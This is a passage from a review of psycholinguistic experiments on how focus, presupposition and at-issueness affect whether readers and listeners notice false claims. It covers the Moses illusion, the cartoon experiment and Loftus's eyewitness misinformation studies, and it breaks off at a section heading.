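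Sturt and colleagues used this method in 2004. One of their passages, about friends at a pub on a stag night, ended with "It was Jamie who really liked the cider", which puts Jamie in focus. Readers noticed more changes to focused words than to unfocused ones. The difference was larger when the new word was close in meaning to the original, like "beer" for "cider", than when it was very different, like "music".

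Sturt and colleagues explained this by granularity, the level of detail at which readers represent a word's meaning. A reader who is focusing on Jamie may register only that he liked some drink, and so miss a change to beer but notice a change to music, which isn't a drink. The Moses illusion could work the same way if readers register an unfocused "Moses" only as some Old Testament patriarch.

Sturt and colleagues compared focused words with unfocused ones, so they couldn't tell whether focus helps the words that have it or harms the others. Sanford, Price and Sanford (2009), in *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences*, added a neutral sentence for comparison. They wrote 24 short passages, each with three versions of one sentence. In the following example, the word that might change is "chair":

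- In focus: "What Simon sat down on was the chair near the beach hut."
- Neutral: "Simon sat down on the chair near the beach hut."
- Out of focus: "It was Simon who sat down on the chair near the beach hut."

Ninety students listened to each passage twice, first in a man's voice and then in a woman's, so that a difference in sound alone wouldn't reveal a change. "Chair" became either "seat", which is close in meaning, or the more distant "rock". After each pair of recordings, the students said whether they had noticed a change, and a reported change counted only if they could name it. Other passages had changes in other places or no change, so it was hard to predict where a change would come.

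| Position of the word | Noticed a change to a similar word | Noticed a change to a different word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In focus | 81% | 91% | 86% |
| Neutral sentence | 66% | 83% | 74% |
| Out of focus | 56% | 74% | 65% |

Focus raised the average by about 12 points compared with the neutral sentence, and moving the focus elsewhere lowered it by about 9. All of these differences were statistically reliable. People therefore seem to give more attention to focused words and less to the others. Baker and Wagner's readers checked subordinate clauses less without checking main clauses more, but a main clause signals importance much less strongly than a cleft does.

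The results gave less support to the granularity explanation. On that explanation, focus should matter most when the new word is similar to the old one. The averages followed this pattern, but the result was not reliable across passages, and Sanford and colleagues found no good evidence for it when they compared unfocused words with neutral ones.

Both differences in the averages have another possible explanation. Speakers naturally stress focused words, and in the recordings these words lasted longer and varied more in pitch than the neutral ones. Listeners may have noticed more changes to them partly because they were easier to hear. The unfocused words sounded much like the neutral ones, so stress can't explain why listeners noticed fewer changes to them. But "It was Simon who sat down on the chair" also presupposes that somebody sat on the chair, whereas the neutral sentence asserts that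 Simon did, so the nine-point drop could come from either focus or presupposition.

Presupposition can't explain the 12-point gain, because the speaker of "What Simon sat down on was the chair" asserts that it was the chair, just as the speaker of the neutral sentence does. This comparison is better evidence for an effect of focus alone, though the reservation about stress still applies. However, it concerns memory for a word rather than detection of a falsehood, and a listener could remember "chair" without asking whether the sentence was true.

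### Time spent on focused words

If readers analyse focused words in more detail, they might also look at them for longer. Lowder and Gordon tested this in *Focus Takes Time* (2015) by tracking the eyes of 39 students as they read sentences that differed in focus. For example, "What the secretary typed was the official memo" puts the memo in focus, "It was the secretary that typed the official memo" takes it out of focus, and "Yesterday the secretary typed the official memo" is neutral.

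On their first pass, readers looked at "memo" for an average of 250 milliseconds when it was in focus, 243 when it was neutral and 234 when it was out of focus. The trend towards longer times with more focus was reliable, as was the difference between the two extremes, but the differences between neighbouring conditions were not. Lowder and Gordon concluded that the degree of focus matters, and that readers spend the extra time encoding the word more deeply.

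In 2010, Birch and Rayner reported the opposite result, that people read focused words faster than neutral ones. They took this to mean that focus makes a word easier to fit into the text. Lowder and Gordon point out that the focused words in that study came later in the sentence, where people tend to read faster anyway. Lowder and Gordon's own comparison is cleaner because they kept the target word at the same place on the line and kept the words next to it the same.

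Even so, 16 milliseconds is a small difference, and readers didn't have to check any of the sentences against what they knew. The recordings of brain activity that Lombardi Vallauri discusses also suggest the opposite. Researchers have interpreted both faster and slower processing as signs that focus helps, so we can't tell from reading times whether it helps readers catch errors.

### Did the early experiments test presupposition at all?

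In 2025, Giunta and colleagues argued that neither Hornby's picture experiments nor Brédart and Modolo's study had compared presupposition with assertion. Both studies used clefts, and some linguists think a cleft only marks topic and focus. If they are right, the results show that people overlook errors in the topic, which supports the focus view.

On the more usual view, in which the second half of a cleft is also presupposed, the results don't favour either explanation. The original Moses question doesn't help decide between them, because Erickson and Mattson didn't compare it with a matching question without its presupposition.

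Definite descriptions avoid this problem if von Fintel is right that they keep their presuppositions when they are in focus. If focus decides what people notice, stressing a false description should make the error about as easy to catch as an asserted one. If presupposition has an effect of its own, people should still miss the error more often than when it is asserted. Giunta and colleagues therefore tested the same false claim in three forms.

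### Combs, toothbrushes and a cat

Giunta and colleagues recruited 90 Italian master's and doctoral students with no background in linguistics, and analysed the answers of 86. The participants watched a cartoon without dialogue, about two and a half minutes long, in which a cat unrolls the toilet paper, flushes a watch down the toilet and chews some toothbrushes, which it dislikes, while its owner showers. They then heard 20 recorded sentences about the cartoon and answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to each, with no time limit.

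Six of the sentences contained the false claims that the researchers were interested in. Three of these claims depended on a definite description, such as "the combs", although there were no combs in the cartoon. The other three depended on a clause of time, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", which the cat never does. Each claim had three versions, translated here from the Italian, with capitals to show stress:

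- Presupposed in the topic: "The CAT did not like the combs."
- Presupposed in focus: "The cat did not like the COMBS."
- Asserted: "There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM."

The versions with a time clause worked the same way. The speaker stressed "shower" in "When the cat scratches its nose, the master is singing in the SHOWER", which left the scratching in the topic. Putting the clause last and stressing "nose" brought the scratching into focus. The asserted version made the scratching a main clause, joined to the rest by "and". Each participant heard only one version of each claim, and the researchers rotated the versions across participants.

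A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. Average accuracy on this scale falls by 0.33 if one person in six switches from a right answer to a wrong one, or if one in three switches from a right answer to "I don't know".

For definite descriptions, participants scored 0.33 lower when the speaker presupposed the false claim in the topic than when the speaker asserted it, and 0.31 lower when the speaker presupposed it in focus. Both drops were clearly reliable. Stressing the word "combs" made almost no difference, even though attention to that word should have been enough to expose the mistake, since the cat had chewed and disliked something else.

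The estimates for time clauses imply smaller drops, about 0.19 for presuppositions in the topic and 0.26 for presuppositions in focus, but the difference between the two triggers could easily be due to chance. Participants also tended to do worse with events than with objects when the speaker asserted them, perhaps because it is harder to be sure that a cat never scratched its nose than that there were no combs.

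### One week later

A week later, the participants judged 20 sentences again without rewatching the cartoon. This time, the speaker asserted all the false claims, as in "There were COMBS". Any difference between the conditions therefore had to come from how the participants had first heard each claim.

| Trigger in the first session | Where the speaker presupposed the claim | Accuracy at once, compared with assertion | Accuracy after a week, compared with assertion |
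|---|---|---|---|
| Definite description | Topic | −0.33 | −0.18 (a trend only) |
| Definite description | Focus | −0.31 | −0.02 (no reliable difference) |
| Clause of time | Topic | −0.19 (implied by the estimates) | −0.24 |
| Clause of time | Focus | −0.26 (implied by the estimates) | −0.22 |

After a week, both drops for clauses of time were reliable. For definite descriptions, the drop for presuppositions in the topic was only a trend (p = 0.09), and presuppositions in focus had practically the same effect as assertions. By then, people accepted more of the false definite-description claims than they rejected, with average accuracy at −0.31 for claims first presupposed in the topic and −0.16 for those first presupposed in focus.

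Giunta and colleagues suggest that accommodation involves two processes. A listener accepts the presupposition for the sake of the conversation, as Stalnaker described, and may separately come to believe it. Stressing "the combs" might interfere with the second process but not the first. Events are more complicated to represent than objects, so listeners might be less able to separate the two processes and might end up believing what they had only meant to accept.

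They call this interpretation speculative, and the evidence for it is weak. For definite descriptions, they directly compared presuppositions in the topic with those in focus and found no reliable difference after a week (p = 0.30). The two triggers also did not differ reliably in how much a focused presupposition misled people (p = 0.18). The same underlying effect can easily approach significance in one test and not in another.

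The gap for definite descriptions narrowed partly because memory for the asserted claims got worse. Over the week, accuracy on false objects that the speaker had asserted fell by 0.39, while accuracy on asserted events hardly changed. A participant who had confidently rejected the combs at first may later have remembered only that somebody had mentioned combs.

### How much of the focus view survives

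The immediate results are evidence against the strong form of the focus view, which holds that presupposition makes no difference once focus is accounted for. People caught an error less often in a stressed phrase than they caught the same error in an assertion. A supporter of the focus view can raise three doubts about this evidence.

The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of focus. Each participant heard only six target sentences, one for each combination of trigger and version, and each trigger had only three different false claims. The reported standard errors imply a margin of roughly 0.2 either way on the difference between topic and focus. Stressing the combs could therefore have recovered a good part of the accuracy that people lost through presupposition, and the experiment would not have shown it.

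Some participants may also have noticed that there were no combs but still answered "I don't know", which lowers the accuracy score. This could explain some of the drop in the topic condition, but it is less convincing for the focus condition. People are more inclined to call a sentence false when the faulty description is outside the topic, as Strawson observed with the king of France and the exhibition.

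The last doubt is about what was in focus. In "The cat did not like the COMBS", the speaker emphasises what the cat disliked, and the existence of the combs stays in the background. In the asserted version, a separate clause states that the combs exist. A supporter of the focus view could say that people catch an error only when the false claim is the main point of a clause. But such a claim is normally an assertion, so the focus view would then mostly agree with the presupposition view. This reply also fits poorly with the Moses experiments, in which emphasising one wrong name was enough to help people notice it.

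Stress may be a weaker signal than a cleft such as "It was Moses who ...". In Brédart and Modolo's study, clefts cut the illusion rate from 34% to 9%. Readers can also tell from a cleft that the writer is contrasting the focused word with other possibilities. The cartoon experiment shows that ordinary stress isn't a dependable way to expose a false presupposition, but it doesn't show that clefts fail to help.

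Focus and presupposition probably both affect what readers notice. Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because people also overlook background claims that aren't presupposed, such as those in Baker and Wagner's subordinate clauses. An error in "the moon of Venus" may be hard to notice because the writer takes the moon for granted, and harder still when the focus of the sentence is a telescope.

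## The view that presupposing a falsehood does not by itself mislead

A presupposed claim is usually not the main topic. When someone mentions "the moon of Venus", the conversation is normally about telescopes or the night sky, and nobody has asked whether the moon exists. Sceptics suspect that people miss the error because it is off topic, and that presupposing it adds little. If they are right, people should miss an asserted error just as easily when it is irrelevant to what they want to know, and someone who wants to know whether Venus has a moon should catch the error even when the writer presupposes it.

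### Changing the question instead of the sentence

An experimenter can change whether a claim is at issue by changing the question that the sentence answers. Suppose a user asks whether Venus has a moon, and an AI model answers, "The moon of Venus is too faint to see without a telescope." This answer presupposes that Venus has a moon, which is what the user asked about. If the user had asked what telescopes are good for, the same sentence would mention the moon only in passing. An answer can also assert in passing that Venus has a moon. If a user asks which planet is hottest, the model might reply, "Venus. It has a moon."

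Mazzarella and Domaneschi (2018), in *Presuppositional effects and ostensive-inferential communication*, argued that speakers can convey their main point through a presupposition, even one that tells the listener nothing new. Giunta, Mazzarella and Domaneschi (2025), in *Are Presuppositions Really Misleading?*, asked participants to judge whether statements were true. They separately varied whether the false statements presupposed or asserted the error and whether the error was at-issue. The speaker was either a suspect, whom people have reason to distrust, or a more reliable witness.

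Participants caught false information more often, and faster, when it was at-issue. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that a claim's relevance affects how well people check it. But participants also identified false assertions faster than false presuppositions, so form had some effect of its own, at least on speed. That result doesn't fit the strongest sceptical claim, that presupposing makes no difference.

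Sceptics can also use this distinction to reinterpret the cartoon experiment, in which people accepted more false claims when the speaker presupposed them. Participants heard each sentence without a preceding question. "There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM" sounds like an attempt to tell the listener about combs. "The cat did not like the COMBS" sounds like an answer to the question of what the cat disliked, and the existence of the combs is not at-issue in that question, however strongly the speaker stresses the word. So the asserted errors were probably at-issue and the presupposed ones probably weren't, which would explain why presupposed errors were harder to catch and why stress hardly helped. The same may be true of the later experiment in which Giunta and colleagues found that presupposing misled both children and adults.

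*At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports a larger, preregistered experiment with an adapted version of the suspect-and-witness task. Four hundred people read a short crime report and then judged whether an informant had answered a policeman's question truthfully. Each participant saw six false answers and six accurate ones. The researchers varied the policeman's question so that the false claim was either what he asked about or background. Suppose a report says that a burglar climbed in through a window, and the informant wrongly mentions a door. The door is what the policeman asked about if his question was how the burglar got in, but background if his question was what the burglar stole.

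Participants were much less accurate when the false claim was in the background than when it was at-issue (p < 0.001). They also took longer to respond when they did catch a background error. The researchers varied the question and did not compare presuppositions with assertions, so the experiment is evidence that at-issueness matters, but it does not show that presupposition has no additional effect.

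As with "the state of Boston", someone who notices that the door is wrong may still call the informant's answer true, because the informant was right about the theft. At-issueness may therefore have a smaller effect on whether people notice a falsehood than on whether they judge the answer true.

At-issueness resembles focus, because speakers normally put the answer to a question in focus. But focus is a feature of the sentence, while at-issueness depends on what the people in the conversation want to know. Two people can read the same sentence about the moon of Venus with different questions in mind, and the one who is wondering about moons should be less likely to be misled. A reader of a long article usually has no explicit question in mind and has to guess from the text which question each sentence is meant to answer.

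### Slowing down at a presupposed contradiction

Sceptics also doubt that people check presuppositions as lightly as the first view claims. If people checked them that lightly, they should hardly react when a presupposition contradicts something they have just read.

Singer, Solar and Spear (2017) tested this in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, which reports four experiments on validation, the routine comparison of incoming text with earlier text and with what the reader knows. Each story introduced something early on, such as a truck or a bus. Later, a character said or thought something about the truck, which was consistent with the story if a truck had been introduced and contradicted it if a bus had been. The sentence either took the truck for granted, treating it as given, or presented it as new.

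Singer, Solar and Spear found that people read the later sentence more slowly when it contradicted the story, and that the delay was about as long for given information as for new information. They got this result with several grammatical constructions and with different distances between the two mentions.

In the fourth experiment, all the critical information was given, and the researchers instead varied whether a character "knew" something about the truck or only "thought" it. A narrator who writes "knew" vouches for what follows, but a character who only thinks something can be wrong without the story contradicting itself. The effect of a mismatch depended on the verb, much as Singer had found in 2006 for new information. Singer, Solar and Spear concluded that readers can validate given information successfully.

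This is good evidence that people don't skip the comparison when a writer presupposes something. It's weaker evidence that they notice the error, because people can slow down at a contradiction without realising it's there.

### Registering an error without noticing it

*Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) describes two experiments that Singer and colleagues published in 2023. Both used the same short stories. In a typical story, the characters see some men playing either chess or a card game. The story turns to other matters, and then a sentence refers to the men playing chess. In the first experiment, people read this sentence and the next one more slowly when it contradicted the earlier scene. In the second, people were asked to judge whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. They judged nearly half of the contradictory sentences to be consistent.

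Frick and Schüler repeated the judgement task in three experiments, with pictures added to some of the stories. People missed at least 40% of the contradictions in each experiment. A picture of the earlier scene did not help when the text already described that scene. When the contradiction was only between the picture and the later sentence, people missed even more.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the first of these experiments, Frick and Schüler excluded 37 people for failing attention checks and analysed the answers of the remaining 180. The stories were only about 16 sentences long, with an average of 69 words of unrelated background before the critical sentence. Readers also knew to look for inconsistencies, because they had to judge every sentence.

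O'Brien and Cook's RI-Val model of reading offers an explanation for the gap. It describes three automatic processes:

- Activation: the words on the page call up related information from earlier in the text or from long-term memory.
- Integration: the reader links the new information to the old where they overlap.
- Validation: a simple comparison of features tests whether the linked information matches.

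These processes continue after the reader has started the next sentence, so the delay can carry over to it. Readers move on as soon as the text seems coherent enough, and they may not become aware of what the comparison has found. The comparison is also rough, so it may miss the difference between men playing cards and men playing chess, which have a good deal in common.

Richter and Maier's two-step model adds a deliberate stage. In the first step, epistemic monitoring, readers register a mismatch quickly and without meaning to. In the second, epistemic elaboration, they think about the mismatch and try to resolve it. Whether they reach the second step depends partly on why they are reading and how much coherence they demand. Frick and Schüler also cite evidence that reading times are only weakly associated with whether people can explicitly identify an inconsistency, which suggests that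 the two measures reflect different processes.

A defender of the first view can use this distinction to suggest that presupposing a claim doesn't affect the first step but makes the second less likely. Readers would then slow down equally at presupposed and asserted contradictions, as Singer, Solar and Spear found, but still report fewer of the presupposed ones. Reading times can't rule this out. Frick and Schüler's results don't settle it either, because they varied the pictures and the consistency of the stories but didn't compare presupposed errors with asserted ones.

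### When presenting something as given helps

The 1982 experiment by Glenberg and colleagues did measure what readers reported. The phrase "this stability" helped readers catch a contradiction, which went against the first view.

Glenberg and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought readers don't try to connect the two sentences without a cue like "this". In that case, they wrote, "new information that contradicts the previous text will be accepted without scrutiny". On the first view, readers instead accept presupposed information this way.

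However, the comparison was confounded. Baker and Wagner note that the sentence with new information had an entirely different structure and no link to the previous sentence. The word "this" may explain most of the effect, since it points back to the text much more directly than most presuppositions do. Singer, Solar and Spear found similar delays for given and new information, with no sign of a general advantage for given information.

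On Baker and Wagner's explanation, the advantage shouldn't extend to factual errors that nothing in the text contradicts. Readers may therefore notice the error more easily when an answer mentions "the moon of Venus" two lines after stating that Venus has no moon than when the answer is consistently wrong about the moon.

According to the RI-Val model, reading also calls up information from long-term memory, so a false fact should prompt some comparison with what the reader knows. But the extent of this seems to vary greatly from person to person. Baker and Wagner cite a 1981 experiment in which Potts, Keller and Rooley found large differences in how much college students used relevant knowledge, even though the students knew the task required it. Potts and Peterson later found that people who neglected their knowledge in one reading task tended to neglect it in another. Such readers could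 easily miss an error whether it was presupposed or asserted.

### Which presupposed claims readers believe

Detection experiments use errors that people could in principle recognise. Readers who know nothing about the subject can only decide how far to believe the text. If presupposing a claim lowers their guard, they should believe it at least as readily as if it were asserted, and perhaps more so.

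Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The weight of words*, a conference poster. Their 200 participants read five short stories, each with two target claims that the writer either asserted or presupposed. Participants then rated test sentences from "definitely false" to "definitely true". One story was about the Nazca lines, enormous drawings that the ancient Paracas people made in the Peruvian desert. One of its target claims was that the lines served as a solar calendar.

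The table gives the difference in average ratings between each kind of presupposition and a plain assertion. The Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference. A factor of 0.33 means that the data fit no difference about three times better, and a factor above 100 is very strong evidence for a difference.

| Trigger | How the story might presuppose the calendar | Difference from assertion (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
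|---|---|---|---|
| Factive verb or phrase | "Many people are not aware that the lines served as a calendar." | +1.4 (−4.5 to 7.3) | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual conditional | "If the lines had not served as a calendar, the floods would have been a surprise." | −0.8 (−6.6 to 5.0) | 0.31 |
| Change-of-state verb | "The lines did not continue to serve as a calendar." | −6.0 (−11.8 to −0.1) | 2.26 |
| Iterative ("again", "anymore") | "The lines did not serve as a calendar anymore." | −12.3 (−18.1 to −6.5) | 695.56 |

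Readers found claims presupposed by factives and counterfactuals about as credible as assertions. The intervals are consistent with a difference of several points either way, and Bayes factors of about a third are only moderate evidence of no difference. Readers clearly gave less credence to claims presupposed by "again" and "anymore" than to assertions. Estimated credence was also lower for change-of-state verbs such as "continue", but the evidence for that difference is weak.

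None of the presupposition triggers made claims reliably more credible than asserting them did. This counts against the idea that people trust a presupposition because it seems to come from their own knowledge. Peters and colleagues compare the way readers fill in a presupposition to the way the brain fills in the part of a scene that falls on the eye's blind spot. In vision, however, a 2017 study by Ehinger and colleagues found that people trusted a pattern filled in this way more than one they had actually seen.

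However, the test may have used claims that readers would believe even when they were plainly asserted. Someone who has never read about the Nazca lines has little reason to doubt that they served as a calendar, so presupposing it may have added little. Lombardi Vallauri's theory is mainly about claims that people would resist if a speaker asserted them, such as the suggestion that their eyes are closed.

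### Why "again" might be weaker

Linguists have suggested that presupposition triggers differ in how much the rest of the sentence depends on what they presuppose. If Venus has no moon, "The moon of Venus is faint" doesn't describe anything. But "He is late again" still means that he is late today, even if he has never been late before. Michael Glanzberg calls triggers like "again" and "too" weak for this reason. A listener can drop the presupposition and keep the rest, and so is under less pressure to accommodate it.

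This could explain the low ratings for "again" and "anymore", but so could the wording of the stories. All the presuppositions of this kind were in negated sentences. A reader who overlooks the last word of "The lines did not serve as a calendar anymore" reads that the lines did not serve as a calendar, which contradicts the target claim. The same happens if a reader overlooks "again" in a sentence about people who did not try to predict eclipses again. This cannot happen with "Many people are not aware that the lines served as a calendar", which contains the target claim in full.

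Peters and colleagues ran a follow-up with 204 people and concluded that a presupposition's credibility depends on both the trigger and its surroundings. The table therefore doesn't rank the words alone, and "again" may rank higher in a plain positive sentence.

Participants who knew something about a topic were only somewhat less inclined to accept false claims about it, whether the claims were asserted or presupposed (an estimated difference of 2.9 points, with a Bayes factor of 8.9).

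### Who gets the blame

Lombardi Vallauri holds that presupposing a claim hides the speaker's responsibility for it. The linguist Oswald Ducrot had similarly described presuppositions as expressing a collective voice rather than the speaker's own. If listeners also hear presuppositions this way, they should be more forgiving when a presupposed claim turns out to be false.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, tested this by measuring how a false claim affects the way people treat the speaker. In one of their stories, the participant supervises a team of designers and finds no projector in the conference room. Two colleagues explain by email. Adam states outright that Louis removed it, while Peter writes that it was Louis who removed it, which presupposes that somebody did. The participant later learns that the projector was only misplaced.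 The participant then chooses which colleague should get a demeaning project, as a measure of punishment, and which one to ask for advice about kindergartens, as a measure of trust.

In the first experiment, 43 people compared a speaker who presupposed the falsehood with one who asserted it. Of these, 49% punished the speaker who presupposed it, and 58% trusted that speaker more, which isn't reliably different from an even split. In a second experiment with a wider range of presupposition triggers, 151 people split almost evenly on both questions. A small difference is still possible, because with that many people the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%.

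The method can detect differences where they exist. When one speaker had sounded certain and the other unsure, 73% of participants punished the certain one and 84% trusted the unsure one. Speakers also lost less trust by hinting at the falsehood than by asserting it. When one colleague had stated that Louis took the projector and another had mentioned only that he gave a presentation at the central office, leaving the participant to conclude that he took it, 73% trusted the second colleague more. A replication gave 70%. When the first colleague had instead presupposed that Louis took the projector, 77% preferred the one who hinted. But participants were not reliably more willing to punish the speaker who had asserted or presupposed the falsehood than the one who had hinted at it.

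"Again" seemed to differ from the other triggers here as well. In the second experiment, 16 of the 21 people who read a story with "again" punished the speaker who had asserted the falsehood rather than the one who had presupposed it. But the researchers had tested each trigger separately, and the result was not significant once they corrected for the number of tests. They then ran another experiment with "again", "also", "too" and "even", and found no reliable difference in either punishment or trust.

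These results count against the idea that speakers can escape blame by presupposing. A speaker who wants to deceive people and keep their trust would do better to hint. However, Peter in the projector story also asserts something false, that the projector is at the central office, and so does Adam, so it isn't surprising that people blamed them about equally. The even split across the other triggers is more persuasive evidence.

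Mazzarella and colleagues also measured blame only after telling participants that the claim was false and reminding them of what each speaker had said. People may hold a speaker fully responsible for a presupposed falsehood once somebody has pointed it out, and still be less likely to notice it themselves than an asserted one. The experiments weaken one reason to think that presuppositions escape scrutiny, but they don't measure how closely people check them.

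### Does extra effort mean less checking?

The brain recordings that show extra effort for presuppositions seem to favour the sceptics. Electrodes on the scalp measure small changes in voltage as someone reads or listens. Two of these changes, the N400 and the P600, peak roughly 400 and 600 milliseconds after a word, and psychologists usually treat larger ones as a sign that the word was harder to understand or to fit into the sentence. In 2018, Domaneschi and colleagues compared both responses across different triggers as people accommodated presuppositions. Peters and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the brain's response depends on the trigger.

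Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Presupposition, attention and cognitive load*, attributes the extra effort to the sentence presenting new information as familiar. The listener finds that it isn't familiar, and repairing this mismatch takes attention that could have gone into checking the information.

To test this reply, researchers would have to measure how much readers check as well as how much effort they spend. One prediction would be that people catch fewer errors when something else makes a sentence harder to process.

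The experiment with the policeman and the informant tests that prediction imperfectly. Half of its 400 participants were reading in a second language, which usually takes more effort. These readers were slower than native speakers but slightly more accurate, whether or not the false claim was at-issue (p = 0.029). *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection* suggests that difficulty can make people reason more carefully, as Alter and colleagues argued in 2007.

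The pattern varied with second-language readers' proficiency, which the researchers used a vocabulary-based test to divide into higher and lower groups. The more proficient readers were the most accurate of all on at-issue errors. The less proficient readers did about as well on these as native speakers, but showed no reliable difference between at-issue and background errors. They may have had too much trouble with the grammar to tell which claims were in the background, and so checked everything about equally.

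This is some evidence that effort need not prevent checking. It doesn't refute Lombardi Vallauri's reply, though. That reply concerns the effort of processing a single phrase at the moment when the listener should be checking it, whereas reading in a second language makes the whole sentence harder. The second-language readers also took extra time, which someone listening to a speech can't do. And the researchers added the comparison by proficiency afterwards.

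### Accepting a presupposition without being misled

Müller's doctoral thesis, *The epistemic pragmatics of presupposition effects* (2024), criticises the idea that presuppositions are inherently manipulative. One common version of this idea is that presupposing lets speakers plausibly deny what they conveyed, and the other is that it forces new beliefs on listeners without their awareness. Müller uses counterexamples and experimental data to argue that both are overstated.

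The results on blame are a problem for the first version, and the Moses research raises an obvious problem for the second. Someone who asks how many animals Nixon took on the ark presupposes that Nixon took some, yet Baker and Wagner report that this question misled no one in Erickson and Mattson's study. If presupposing a claim were enough to get it accepted, the Nixon question should have misled people too.

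Müller works within relevance theory, which explains communication by listeners' expectation that what they hear will be worth the effort of understanding it. On this approach, understanding an utterance is separate from accepting it, so people can fully understand a sentence whose presupposition is false. Everyone understands the Nixon question, for example, but they refuse to answer it as asked.

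But people do accept the Moses question, so Müller has to explain why vigilant listeners overlook an obvious error. Part of the explanation is that checking has to take little effort, which makes it imperfect. The rest depends on a distinction between three kinds of accommodation. In the first, the listener accommodates consciously, as when someone hears that a colleague is late because her camel wouldn't wake up and decides to go along with it. In the second, the listener accommodates without noticing, and a belief changes. In the third, the listener also fails to notice, but no belief changes. Müller regards only the second kind as a threat to epistemic vigilance.

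Most detection experiments record only whether the participant objected, so they can't separate the second kind from the third. A student who answers "two" to the Moses question and can still name Noah a few minutes later seems to belong to the third kind. The students in Baker and Wagner's underlining task seem to belong there too, because they still knew the correct fact for every error counted as missed.

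Even given Müller's distinction, such failures can still do harm in some settings. An editor who overlooks "the moon of Venus" may still know that Venus has no moon, but print the mistake anyway. Readers who never learned whether Venus has a moon may come to believe that it does.

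## Whether presupposed falsehoods become memories and beliefs

Unlike a reader who never learned whether Venus has a moon, an eyewitness can check a falsehood against their own memory. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether a false presupposition can still change what witnesses report. If people are less critical of a claim when it is presupposed, witnesses should come to believe presupposed falsehoods more often than asserted ones. On Müller's account, witnesses might instead leave the falsehood unchallenged but still believe what they saw.

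### A broken headlight and a stop sign

Loftus and Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a multi-car accident, then gave them a questionnaire. Six of its 22 questions asked whether the students had seen a particular object. Three of the objects were in the film and three weren't. Half the students read questions like "Did you see the broken headlight?" and the other half read "Did you see a broken headlight?" *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) reports that students were more likely to say they had seen an object when the question used "the", whether or not the object was in the film.

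The two questions differ by one word, so little besides the presupposition can explain the result. But the students answered immediately, and the question was about the headlight itself. Someone who wasn't sure could have taken "the" as a hint that there was a broken headlight and guessed "yes" without remembering one.

Loftus therefore presupposed an object in one question and asked about it in a later one. In the first of four experiments, 150 students watched a car run a stop sign and cause a five-car collision. Loftus then asked half of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign", and the other half how fast it was going "when it turned right". Nine questions later, 53% of the first group said they had seen a stop sign, compared with 35% of the second.

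There was a stop sign, so the first question may only have strengthened a memory the students already had. Loftus also considered the "construction hypothesis", that students pictured the scene again to estimate the speed and added a stop sign because the question presupposed one, whether or not they remembered it. A false presupposition can distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody has a memory of a missing object to strengthen.

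### The school bus, a week later

In another of the experiments, 150 students watched a car accident and estimated the speed of a white sports car on a country road. For half of them, the question added that the car had "passed the barn", although there was no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the others.

Loftus wondered whether the word "barn" alone had caused this. So in the last experiment, three groups of 50 students watched a film that was shot from inside a car and ended with the car hitting a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another answered questions that presupposed the same things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Both groups also answered 40 ordinary questions, which helped hide the other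 five. The third group answered only the ordinary questions. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions.

| What the film didn't show | Said "yes" after no earlier question about it | Said "yes" after a direct question | Said "yes" after a presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A school bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| A truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| A centre line on the country road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
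| A woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| A barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Asking directly about a missing object nearly doubled the false reports, and presupposing it nearly doubled them again. Even so, about 70% of the answers in the presupposition group were correct. The most common false report was of a woman pushing a carriage. Even among people who had read nothing about her, a quarter reported seeing her. A man pushed the carriage in the film, so this error resembles the Moses illusion.

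In the remaining experiment, the questions presupposed a wrong number. Forty students watched a film in which eight demonstrators burst into a classroom, then answered a question about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, their estimates of the number of demonstrators averaged 6.40 and 8.85, respectively. Only a tenth of each group gave the number they had read. Without those students, the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50, which suggests that some people had compromised between the film and the question. However, the difference between these two averages is statistically reliable only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

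Psychologists call this kind of change in testimony the misinformation effect. In a review, Loftus et al. (2025) treat it as evidence that memory is malleable. Whether it is also evidence about presupposition depends on what the students in the other groups read.

### Two different questions about a bus

Students in the direct group were asked "Did you see a school bus in the film?", so those who circled "no" denied seeing one. Students in the presupposition group were asked "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" and could circle "no" without disputing that there was a bus. When both groups were asked about the bus a week later, students in the direct group who had denied seeing it could repeat their earlier answer, while the presupposition group was judging the matter for the first time. Some of the gap between the direct group's 15.6% and the presupposition group's 29.2%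 may therefore be because saying "no" earlier protected students in the direct group.

That protection can't have been complete, since students in the direct group still reported seeing objects that weren't there more often than students who had never read about them. But the presupposing question also gave people more to imagine. Someone trying to remember children climbing aboard a bus has to picture the bus, and might picture it just as vividly if an earlier sentence had asserted that it was there.

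The barn experiment avoids the first problem because everyone estimated the speed of the same car. But only one group read about a barn, so the mention alone could have produced the effect. Loftus kept the question constant in one experiment and the mention constant in the other, but never both together. To do that, she could have added a group who read "There was a school bus in the film. Did you see the children getting on it?" Masia, Garassino and colleagues, in *Recalling presupposed information*, also note that her design couldn't reveal a difference between presupposing and asserting.

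A later study has the same weakness. In 1996, Fiedler and colleagues asked some people who had seen a video whether "the shopping basket near the wardrobe" was made of bast, a plant fibre, and asked others whether there was a shopping basket in the corridor. There was no basket in the video, and people later "recognised" missing objects more often after the presupposing kind of question. Smith and Raymond-Tremblay (2017), in *L'influence des présuppositions sur les témoignages sollicités par questions*, conclude from this that presupposing misinforms people more than asserting does. But the second question doesn't assert that there was a basket. It asks people to consider whether there was one, which helps them notice that there wasn't.

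### A French-language replication

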